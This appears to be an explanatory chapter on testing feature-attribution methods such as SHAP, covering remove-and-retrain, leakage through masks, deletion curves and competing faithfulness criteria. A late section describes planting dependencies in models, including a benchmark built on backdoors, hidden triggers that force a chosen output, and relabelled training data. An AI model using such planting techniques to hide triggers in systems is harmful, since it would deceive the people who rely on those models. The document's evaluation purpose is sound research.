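Several popular attribution methods then did no better than random rankings. The table gives ImageNet accuracy when only the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tenth of the pixels remains. A good method should give high accuracy with the top tenth and low accuracy with the bottom tenth.

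| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 63.3% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 53.4% | 10.4% |

The gradient method scores a pixel by its gradient, which is how steeply the model's output changes as that pixel changes. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop modifies how the gradient passes back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

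Hooker and colleagues introduced the keep version in the appendix as KAR ("keep and retrain") and said it distinguishes poorly between methods. In the table, scores span about 18 percentage points when pixels are kept and 60 when they are removed. The researchers concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding those whose removal does the most damage.

The best method also differs between the two versions. VarGrad ranks first when the top features are removed and last when they are kept, where it is 10 points worse than random. Crowding could explain this, because Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared seem to remove whole objects, and the pixels of one object are often substitutes for each other.

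### Models that ignore some of their features

Hooker and colleagues warned against applying ROAR unchanged to models that select features, such as a lasso or a decision stump (a tree with a single split). If such a model uses one of two redundant features, deleting that feature does not lower accuracy, because the retrained model can use the other. A random ranking can then appear better than the best possible one.

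One of their remedies is to mask the features the model is known to ignore before any retraining. This fixes the earlier example, in which the full model uses $x_1$ and ignores its copy, $x_2$. With $x_2$ masked throughout, deleting $x_1$ lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, while deleting $x_2$ changes nothing, so the correct ranking now scores better.

The features to mask are those with zero weight in a lasso, or those that no tree splits on in a boosted tree model. With that list, an analyst can also check directly whether the ranking puts an ignored feature near the top. Masking helps less with large ensembles, which may split on nearly every feature at least once. The other proposed remedy is to recompute the importance scores after each retraining, but those scores describe the new models instead of the one under test.

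### The sign problem

In November 2025, Cai and colleagues argued that ROAR's poor results for Integrated Gradients came partly from the order in which ROAR removes pixels. Many attribution methods give positive scores to evidence for the predicted class and negative scores to evidence against it. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes strongly negative pixels last, even though they may be very informative about the class.

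Suppose a vertical stroke appears in every handwritten 1 and every 7. In an image of a 7, the stroke may get a negative score because it also suggests a 1, so ROAR leaves it in. In an image of a 1, it gets a positive score, so ROAR removes it. This removal makes the stroke more informative. A digit with the stroke was equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 before, but now it must be a 7, so a retrained network can identify the 7s with certainty.

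Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this for features that two or more classes share. They also show that a pixel can raise the network's raw score for a class and still lower that class's probability, if it raises the scores of other classes more. So negative pixels inside the object do not always mean the explanation is bad.

The simplest fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Standard global SHAP rankings already average absolute values, so the sign problem mostly affects rankings built from signed scores.

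Cai and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about keep-and-retrain. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce only positive scores, so ROAR ranked their pixels by magnitude but ranked those of the basic methods by signed value. Part of the wide spread in the removal results may come from this mismatch rather than from ROAR's ability to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch explains only a small part. When they squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging over noisy copies, those methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. But they still left far more accuracy than the 10% or 11% left by VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared.

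Cai and colleagues ran both versions on three small image collections. The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on a tenth of the pixels, using Integrated Gradients to select which pixels to keep or remove.

| Images | All pixels | Random 10% | Top 10% kept | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.0% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 94.4% | 63.3% | 83.9% | 79.5% |
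| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.0% | 60.7% |

On MNIST, keeping the top-ranked pixels makes Integrated Gradients look almost perfect, while removing them makes it look much worse than a random ranking. Ordinary redundancy can't explain both results, because if any tenth of the pixels held enough information, a random tenth would also give about 99% accuracy. The way the method chooses pixels makes even its lowest-ranked tenth unusually informative. The sign problem is one explanation, and the positions of the missing pixels are another.

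### Updating only part of the network

Full retraining is slow for large networks, and it lets the new network learn from information that the original ignored. Cai and colleagues propose fine-tuning the explained network on the altered images instead. Keep and fine-tune (KAFT) updates all the weights but uses only 20% of the training images. KAFT-C uses 10% of the images and updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They report that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than full retraining. A matching removal test, |RAFT-C|, ranks pixels by the size of their attribution scores and also updates only the last layer.

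Freezing the earlier layers brings the test closer to measuring what the trained model relies on. Those layers still extract the patterns that the original network learned, so a pixel that didn't affect their output can't easily become useful.

Retraining only the last layer brings back some of the problem that retraining was meant to solve, because the frozen layers still receive images unlike any they were trained on. With a random tenth of the pixels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% after full retraining but only 19.1% after retraining the last layer. Guessing gives 10%.

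When the top-ranked pixels were kept, Integrated Gradients' lead over random pixels on MNIST grew from 20 points with full retraining to 64 with KAFT-C, but on CIFAR-10 it shrank from 21 points to 12. In the removal test, taking out the method's top 90% of pixels left MNIST accuracy at 11.4%, close to guessing and well below the 32.9% for random removal. On CIFAR-10, the method did no better than random removal, leaving accuracy at 19.7% compared with 19.1%.

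When Cai and colleagues applied KAFT-C to a larger network called Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients, which was expected to win, was nearly indistinguishable from random. They concluded that Integrated Gradients had failed on that network. They may be right, but if users trust the test even when the expected method loses, then the test doesn't gain much support when that method wins.

### How the shape of a mask can give away the label

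When a method chooses different pixels for each image, the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good method marks the object's pixels as important, so ROAR blanks out the left side in some images and the right side in others. The retrained network can then infer the object's side from the position of the blank area. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a low score.

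Rong and colleagues separate this effect from the information in the surviving pixels. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after the gaps are filled. With $I$ for mutual information,

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The test should measure $I(x';C\mid M)$, the information about $C$ in the pixel values once the mask is known. The term $I(M;C)$ is the information about $C$ in the mask alone. The last term can offset $I(M;C)$, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the filled image, which is nearly always possible when every missing pixel has the same colour.

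The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10, without pixel values, and for one attribution method it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report a more extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, with a method that keeps pixels. The method, L2X, trains one network to select pixels and another to classify the image from those pixels. L2X was still 96.0% accurate when it could select only one pixel per digit. A single pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, but the selecting network can recognise the digit and use the pixel's position as a code for it.

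To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate classifier on images with randomly chosen pixels missing, so that the positions of the missing pixels gave no information about the label. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%. They warn that ROAR can't detect this kind of encoding, because it trains the new network on the coded selections, and the network can learn the code.

Masks built from SHAP scores can leak too, even though SHAP doesn't train a selecting network, because its scores for a single case depend on the prediction for that case. Some of the 99.0% accuracy that Cai and colleagues obtained by keeping a tenth of each MNIST image may therefore come from the positions of the kept pixels.

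Deleting the same columns for every case avoids the problem. The mask is then constant, so $I(M;C)$ and $I(M;C\mid x')$ are both zero, and the retrained model can learn only from the remaining columns. This is an advantage of testing a global SHAP ranking on tabular data. An analyst who instead blanked out each patient's own top five features would lose this advantage, because the new model could learn from which values were missing.

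*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the safe version on an income table and a credit card default table. It averages each feature's scores over the training rows, replaces the top 5% to 50% of columns with their averages in every row, and retrains. The income table has 104 columns, many of them yes-or-no columns that each represent one category of a variable. Deleting one of those may not hurt the retrained model, since a person who belongs to none of the other categories must belong to the missing one. Deleting all of a variable's columns together avoids this redundancy.

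For images, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask much harder to see. With a single fill colour, keeping the top pixels and removing them produced unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61, so leakage from the mask probably caused much of the disagreement, although some remained.

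### Better scores with less information about the model

Even without leakage, a ranking can score well in a removal test while revealing nothing about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* argues this using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The inequality implies that altering an explanation can't add information about the model if the alteration uses only the explanation. If such an alteration improves the ROAR score, the improvement isn't evidence of a better explanation.

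In the paper's counterexample, the features $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips, and the target equals $X_1$. A model may rely on either feature, and a faithful explanation ranks that feature first. If the model relies on $X_2$, ROAR removes $X_2$ and the retrained model predicts perfectly from $X_1$, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible score. An altered explanation that always ranks $X_1$ first, regardless of which feature the model uses, gets the best possible score, because the retrained model can only guess without $X_1$.

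This example involves no images and no masks that vary from case to case, so it also applies to columns in a table. A model that relied on $X_2$ would be useless, and its accuracy would show that. In practice, the danger is greater with a model that predicts fairly well but misses some informative features, because a ranking of what is informative in the data could then score better than a ranking of what the model uses.

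The paper also tested the idea on three image collections by blurring the attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It had the same effect in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, the variant Rong and colleagues designed to limit leakage.

This seems to happen because removing a blurry map's top pixels deletes connected areas instead of scattered pixels. With 50% of each bird photograph removed at random, a retrained network was 71.0% accurate if the missing pixels were scattered but only 28.2% accurate if they formed one rectangle. Neither mask used any information about the model. The network can use neighbouring pixels in place of scattered missing ones, but a rectangle removes those neighbours too.

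This probably explains much of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which removed whole objects. Removing a whole object from an image is like deleting $A$ and $A'$ together. In a table, a ranking that happens to group correlated columns near the top will cause a large loss. Random sets of the same size are a weak control because they rarely contain a whole group. A stricter control would delete other groups that are as strongly correlated as the top $k$.

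### Removal tests on tabular data

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, tried remove-and-retrain on house prices in Bangalore and on electron collisions recorded at CERN. They ranked features with KernelSHAP and with Integrated Gradients, replaced some or all of them with their average or most common values, and retrained a neural network after each replacement.

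The error rose in nearly a straight line as Hama and colleagues removed more features, so losing the supposedly important ones raised it about as much as losing the others. They suggest that neither method found the important features, or that the remaining features could replace them. The collision data make the second explanation plausible, because only 8 of the 16 features are independent and the rest can be calculated from them. Hama and colleagues were surprised that ranking by signed values did almost as well as ranking by absolute values, but this would be expected if removing the important features has no more effect than removing others.

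*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, from September 2026, had clearer results. Its larger dataset contains 2.6 million answers from about 18,000 students, and boosted trees use 13 features to predict whether each answer is correct. The researchers ranked the features with TreeSHAP on validation students and scored the retrained models on other students. For comparison, they deleted ten random sets of features for each $k$, as well as the top features ranked by split gain and by permutation importance. The full model's AUC was 0.777.

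| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random (standard deviation) | TreeSHAP's extra loss over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 (0.018) | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 (0.023) | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 (0.024) | 0.103 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 (0.022) | 0.076 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 (0.051) | 0.121 |

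Deleting TreeSHAP's top feature lowered AUC by 0.034 more than deleting a random one, about twice the standard deviation between draws. The difference grew to 0.121 with nine features, but the standard deviation grew too. With ten random draws, the p-value for any one comparison can't be below 1/11, or 0.09. The evidence is stronger taken together, because deleting TreeSHAP's top features lowered AUC by more than the random average in every comparison.

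The other two rankings did about as well as TreeSHAP. Removing the top seven features caused a larger loss under permutation importance than under TreeSHAP, but removing the top five caused a smaller one. The researchers conclude that a reasonable importance ranking beats chance in this test. They also conclude that TreeSHAP isn't uniquely faithful, which a comparison with random sets alone would not have shown.

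The study didn't include a test that kept only the top features, but one of its other experiments comes close. Deleting three low-ranked features about students' position in the course and their sessions lowered AUC by 0.001, so the other ten were enough to get nearly the same AUC. Deleting the top nine lowered it by 0.209. These results resemble the pattern in which the top features are enough and the others can't replace them.

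Some of the top features could still replace each other. Deleting the top feature, problem difficulty, lowered the model's score by 0.044. Deleting all four measures of a student's earlier performance also lowered it by 0.044, and deleting both measures of response time lowered it by 0.007. These losses add up to 0.095, but deleting the top five features, which are only some of the features in these three groups, lowered the score by 0.130. Each group had partly compensated for the loss of the others, so deleting one group at a time understated how much the features mattered together.

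The removal test also uncovered two errors in the data preparation. An early version of the skill-difficulty column measured how often students answered a skill correctly, leaving out the answer in the current row. For any one skill, that average takes only two values, depending on whether the omitted answer was right, so the column revealed the answers in the training rows. It accounted for about 36% of total SHAP importance, and the AUC for new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until the researchers corrected the column.

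In the smaller dataset, duplicate rows leaked answers into the features that summarise a student's recent results. The AUC rose from 0.805 with one feature removed to 0.817 with two, but this rise disappeared after the researchers removed the duplicates.

SHAP may well have been right about the model in the case of the faulty difficulty column. The trees did rely on that column, which made their predictions for new students worse. A removal test can count such a ranking as a failure because it favors rankings that put the features that help accuracy first, and those aren't always the features the model uses. If the score rises after the top features are removed, the analyst should check the data for leakage before blaming the ranking.

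## Testing the ranking on the trained model itself

A retrained model is a different model, so retraining can't establish what the full model relies on. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving retraining out of a large benchmark in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They wrote that retraining is informative but can mislead when "retrained models can swap dependence among correlated input features". In the copied-feature example, dependence shifts from $x_1$ to its copy, $x_2$.

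A frozen-model test leaves the trained model alone and changes its inputs. For a global SHAP ranking, the steps are:

1. Choose a rule for replacing the values of hidden features.
2. Hide the highest-ranked feature in every test row and run the full model.
3. Record how far the outputs moved and how much accuracy changed.
4. Hide the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking until every feature is hidden.
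5. Repeat the procedure with the features in random order, for comparison.

With 19 features, one pass down the ranking requires scoring the test rows 20 times but no training. The change in the model's output measures reliance better than the change in accuracy does, because a model can rely on a feature that makes its predictions worse, and hiding that feature may raise accuracy.

Frozen-model and retraining tests can give different results. In the crop study, both rankings passed when the researchers hid bands from the trained networks, but retraining showed that only one had the better five bands at the top.

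### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the model's output or accuracy against the number of features hidden, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts with every feature hidden and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. The area under the curve reduces each one to a single number. With $d$ features and a score of $s_k$ after $k$ steps, it is

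$$\text{Area}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A small area is good for deletion, and a large area is good for insertion. In an example from Hama and colleagues, a network classifies a photograph as an albatross with high confidence, and the deletion area is 0.27. Roughly speaking, 27% of the pixels have to turn black before the network stops recognising the bird.

The area under the curve works less well for numerical predictions such as house prices, which don't fall to zero when every feature is hidden. Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line from the first output to the last and measure the area between the line and the curve. For an additive model, this area averages zero over random feature orders. Interactions can shift that average, which is another reason to run random orders.

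On their house-price and particle-collision data, KernelSHAP did best overall in these tests, and Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster. But neither method stood out in their retraining test on the same data.

They also show that SHAP's order gives the best curve for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression, but that interactions can make a different order better. Suppose the model is $f=2\max(a,b)+0.8c$, all three features equal 1, and hidden features are set to 0. The SHAP values are 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0.8 for $c$.

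| Order | Outputs as features are inserted | Area | Outputs as features are deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ (SHAP) | 0, 2, 2, 2.8 | 1.80 | 2.8, 2.8, 0.8, 0 | 1.67 |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | 0, 2, 2.8, 2.8 | 2.07 | 2.8, 2.8, 2, 0 | 2.07 |

SHAP's order does better than the alternative on the deletion test but worse on the insertion test. Inside the model, $a$ and $b$ are substitutes, so adding $b$ when $a$ is already present doesn't change the output. Redundant features near the top of a correct ranking can therefore lower its insertion score even without retraining.

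Differences in area can also be too small to interpret. *Causal SHAP* (2025) reports better insertion scores for its own variant of SHAP, but on one dataset that variant scored 0.859, while three others scored 0.853 to 0.859. The reported spread of each score was between 0.02 and 0.03.

### What to put in place of a hidden feature

Three replacements are common for tabular data:

- The mean: every hidden value becomes the column's average.
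- A random draw: the hidden values come from randomly chosen training rows, as under the marginal rule.
- Imputation: a statistical model predicts the hidden values from the features that remain visible.

Replacing a feature with its mean is the quickest option but can create effects that no real case shows. Suppose $x$ is always +1 or −1, with an average of 0, and the model's output is $x^2$. The output is 1 for every real case, so $x$ makes no difference. Replacing $x$ with its mean changes the output to 0, whereas replacing it with values drawn at random from the data leaves the output at 1.

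The choice between random draws and imputation matters most when features are correlated. In the copied-feature example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, and the full model uses $x_1$ to reach 90% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy when only one of the two is visible.

| Treatment of the other feature | Only $x_1$ visible | Only $x_2$ visible |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90% | 50% |
| Random draws, outputs averaged | 90% | 50% |
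| Imputation | 90% | 90% |
| Deleted, and a new model trained | 90% | 90% |

When the mean or random draws replace the hidden features, a ranking that puts $x_2$ first fails, as it should if the question is what the model uses. Imputation recovers $x_1$ from its copy, so the wrong ranking passes, as it does after retraining. The test therefore requires both a frozen model and replacement values that don't recover the hidden features from the visible ones.

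Another weakness of imputation is that its results depend on how well the statistical model describes the data. *ExplainerPFN* notes the same problem for conditional SHAP values, which inherit errors from the method used to estimate the relationships between features.

The replacement values should also match the value function used to compute the ranking. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting marginal TreeSHAP by default and discussing the conditional version when correlations are structural, such as when one column is a function of another. Random draws suit the marginal ranking. However, this match also gives marginal SHAP an advantage over other methods in the test, as Covert and colleagues' experiment with digits showed.

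### The TreeExplainer benchmark

All three replacements appear in the benchmark that Lundberg and colleagues built for TreeExplainer, their software for computing TreeSHAP values. The 2019 preprint used 21 metrics. Three covered speed, whether the scores add up to the model's output, and whether the method guarantees consistency. The other 18 were frozen-model tests, one for each combination of three choices:

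- whether to keep or remove the top features;
- whether to rank features by how much they raise the output, by how much they lower it, or by the size of their effect in either direction;
- whether to replace hidden features with the mean, random draws or imputed values.

In each test, Lundberg and colleagues ranked the features separately for each case, hid them in stages and calculated the area under the curve of the model's accuracy or output. They used accuracy when they ranked features by the size of the effect, and output in the other tests. They averaged the curves over 100 test cases and ten models trained on different splits.

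TreeExplainer did best overall among eight methods on data from patients with kidney disease and on two simulated datasets. This is good evidence that its scores for single predictions track how tree models respond to hidden features. But TreeExplainer's designers also designed the benchmark, and it has an advantage on the metrics for additivity and consistency because Shapley values have those properties by definition. The benchmark also didn't test global rankings.

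Lundberg and colleagues included imputation to avoid impossible inputs, such as a patient with anaemia and a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood). They warned that it favors methods that give credit to correlated features. The 2020 version dropped the six imputation metrics, leaving 15. Dropping them fits that version's definition of SHAP values, which uses the marginal rule.

### The problem of unnatural inputs

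Without imputation, a frozen-model test often runs the model on cases that could not exist. If an analyst hid catheter days in Gao and colleagues' infection model by replacing each patient's value with another patient's, some patients would have twelve catheter days but no catheter, a combination that never appears in the training data.

Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR because a trained model has not seen inputs with features removed, which makes it unclear why its accuracy falls on them. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal reject that argument for a single trained model. They reply that if the model's output changes when its inputs are changed, the cause is clear. Training on such inputs would produce a different model.

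They object instead that the training data do little to determine a model's output on unfamiliar inputs, so that output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the analyst replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. The importance score is the difference between an output the model learned and one it didn't. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned, so it misleads them even if the calculation is correct.

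This objection mostly disappears if the columns are nearly independent, because random draws then produce ordinary-looking rows. When strong correlations between columns make those rows unrealistic, imputation gives more natural ones, but a wrong ranking can then pass the test.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. They add a second copy of every training text, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to missing words. The test then runs on the model that people will use, not on a separate evaluation model like the one Jethani and colleagues trained.

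Some language models get this kind of training anyway. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns to fill in randomly masked words. Masking a word to measure its importance therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. For a table, an analyst could blank out random cells during training, since many boosted-tree programs accept missing values. This has to happen before the model goes into use, because retraining an existing model this way would produce a new model, which might rely on other features.

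### Comparing the two models case by case

Analysts who have already trained a reduced model can learn more from it by comparing its individual predictions with the full model's. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. In the earlier example with an accuracy gap of 1 point, the models disagreed on 60 of the 1,000 test cases, or 6%.

Whether 6% is a lot depends on how often two full models disagree when only the training seed changes. If they also disagree on 6% of cases, deleting the features made no visible difference. If they disagree on only 1%, the deleted features affected many predictions even though accuracy barely fell.

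Comparing the two models' predicted probabilities reveals more than comparing their yes-or-no answers. Listing the patients whose probabilities differ most can help identify the few for whom a deleted feature mattered a lot.

The differences between the two models' outputs can also test the SHAP values of single cases. Suppose the true average outcome is the sum of one part that depends only on the kept features and another that depends only on the deleted ones, and the two groups of features are independent. If both models predict as well as their features allow, the full model's output minus the reduced model's equals the sum of the deleted features' SHAP values in every case. An analyst can plot these differences against the SHAP sums. A close match supports the individual SHAP values, which the accuracy gap does not test. A poor match is harder to interpret, because when features are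 correlated, the reduced model can use the kept features to make up for some of the deleted information.

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that two models use the same features, as the copied-feature example makes clear.

### Planting a dependence and looking for it

Inserting shortcut words into the training texts is one way to give a model a known dependence for an explanation method to find. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) changed the labels instead. They picked two words at random, found every training review that contained both, and gave all those reviews the label that was less common among them. A model trained on the altered labels should learn that the two words together predict that label.

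They then checked that the model had learned the rule, and continued only if its predictions matched the rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews. The average match was 95%. Finally, they explained predictions for test reviews whose labels the rule had flipped, and counted how many of the two words appeared among the top one to five features.

Sippy and colleagues repeated this for three collections of reviews and five kinds of model, with five random choices of words each time. No method was always best, but a greedy method that removes whichever word changes the output most did best on most of the complex models. SHAP beat the greedy method on single decision trees but did consistently worse than the alternatives on boosted trees, perhaps because the researchers used a general-purpose version instead of TreeSHAP. They caution that the greedy method may suit simple word rules better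 than other kinds of data.

Correlated features complicate this test too. If a planted word nearly always occurs with another word, the model may learn the other word instead, and a faithful explanation will then look wrong. This can happen even when the model's predictions match the planted rule. Sippy and colleagues therefore average over many random rules and use the scores only to compare methods, not as absolute measures of faithfulness.

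Later studies vary the design:

- *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set. Accuracy on ships with the patch fell as the share rose, which showed that the network had learned the shortcut, and the share of attribution on the patch rose too. The method tested was not SHAP.
- Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen answer.
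- *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reversed the test by adding irrelevant material to the inputs and checking whether a SHAP-based method gave it low scores.

A test with a planted feature needs a control, because an explanation method might highlight the feature whether or not the model uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions, including SHAP's, depend more on how much a feature stands out than on whether it helps with the task. In a well-known case it discusses, a method highlighted a photographer's watermark that happened to distinguish horses from cars. Many people concluded that such methods reveal shortcuts. To support that conclusion, researchers would also need to train a model on images where the watermark is unrelated to the label and check that the highlighting disappears.

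The same design works for tabular data. An analyst could relabel the patients who meet some simple condition, train a new model on the new labels, confirm that it learned the rule, and see where SHAP ranks the features in that condition. A good result makes SHAP more credible for similar models and data, but the original model's ranking still needs its own test because this one uses a specially trained model.

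### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Researchers can also intervene inside a model, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did in October 2026 with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and calculated SHAP values for the probe.

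They then increased each of the 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. As noted earlier, the sizes of the SHAP scores correlated modestly with the sizes of the effects (0.26 and 0.28). For direction, the correlations were −0.05 for the linear probe and −0.16 for the neural-network probe, neither of them significant.

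The result for direction looks damaging, but the way the study averaged SHAP values largely explains it in the linear case. Unlike a standard global ranking, it averaged signed values. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the signed average is

$$\Phi_j=w_j\left(\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{test}}-\bar{x}_j^{\,\text{background}}\right)$$

The two averages in brackets come from random samples of the same collection of reviews, so the difference between them is sampling error. Its sign is random, so even perfectly correct SHAP values would give a correlation near zero. The probe's weights, which keep their signs, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Sampling error may have weakened the correlation for size as well.

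The researchers applied SHAP to the probe but measured the effects on GPT-2. A feature can help the probe classify reviews without affecting GPT-2's next word, in which case a correct SHAP value for the probe would count as an error. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how well SHAP describes the model it is applied to.

The study also tested SHAP on known changes. The researchers made 100 sentence pairs for each of two edits, either adding a clause that expressed a feeling to a neutral sentence or deleting the one emotional word from a sentence. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the internal features that had changed than to those that hadn't. The AUC was 0.79 for additions but 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions. The researchers suggest that deleting a word makes small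 changes to many features.

SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with each other much more closely than with the measured effects, so agreement between explanation methods can't replace testing the model. For the neural-network probe, the correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

### Why the criteria disagree

Even tests on the same frozen model can prefer different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November. They compare three criteria for explanations of single predictions:

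- Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the loss in output when only the top features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the loss when the top features are removed. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Hiding one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three possible explanations, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness calculated from the top two features of each.

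| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of hiding each feature alone, but its top two features by themselves produce an output of only 1. The criteria disagree because they test different claims about the model, not because of measurement error. A list of scores alone doesn't show which of these claims is intended.

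Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must depend on the purpose of the explanation. They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected credit applicants, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. SHAP splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications.

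Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also miss reasons. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear.

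The right test for a global SHAP ranking likewise depends on the claim. To support the claim that the model's outputs depend on the top five features, an analyst should hide those five in the trained model and measure how much the outputs change. To support the claim that the five are enough for this model, the analyst should hide all the other features and check that the outputs stay close to the originals.
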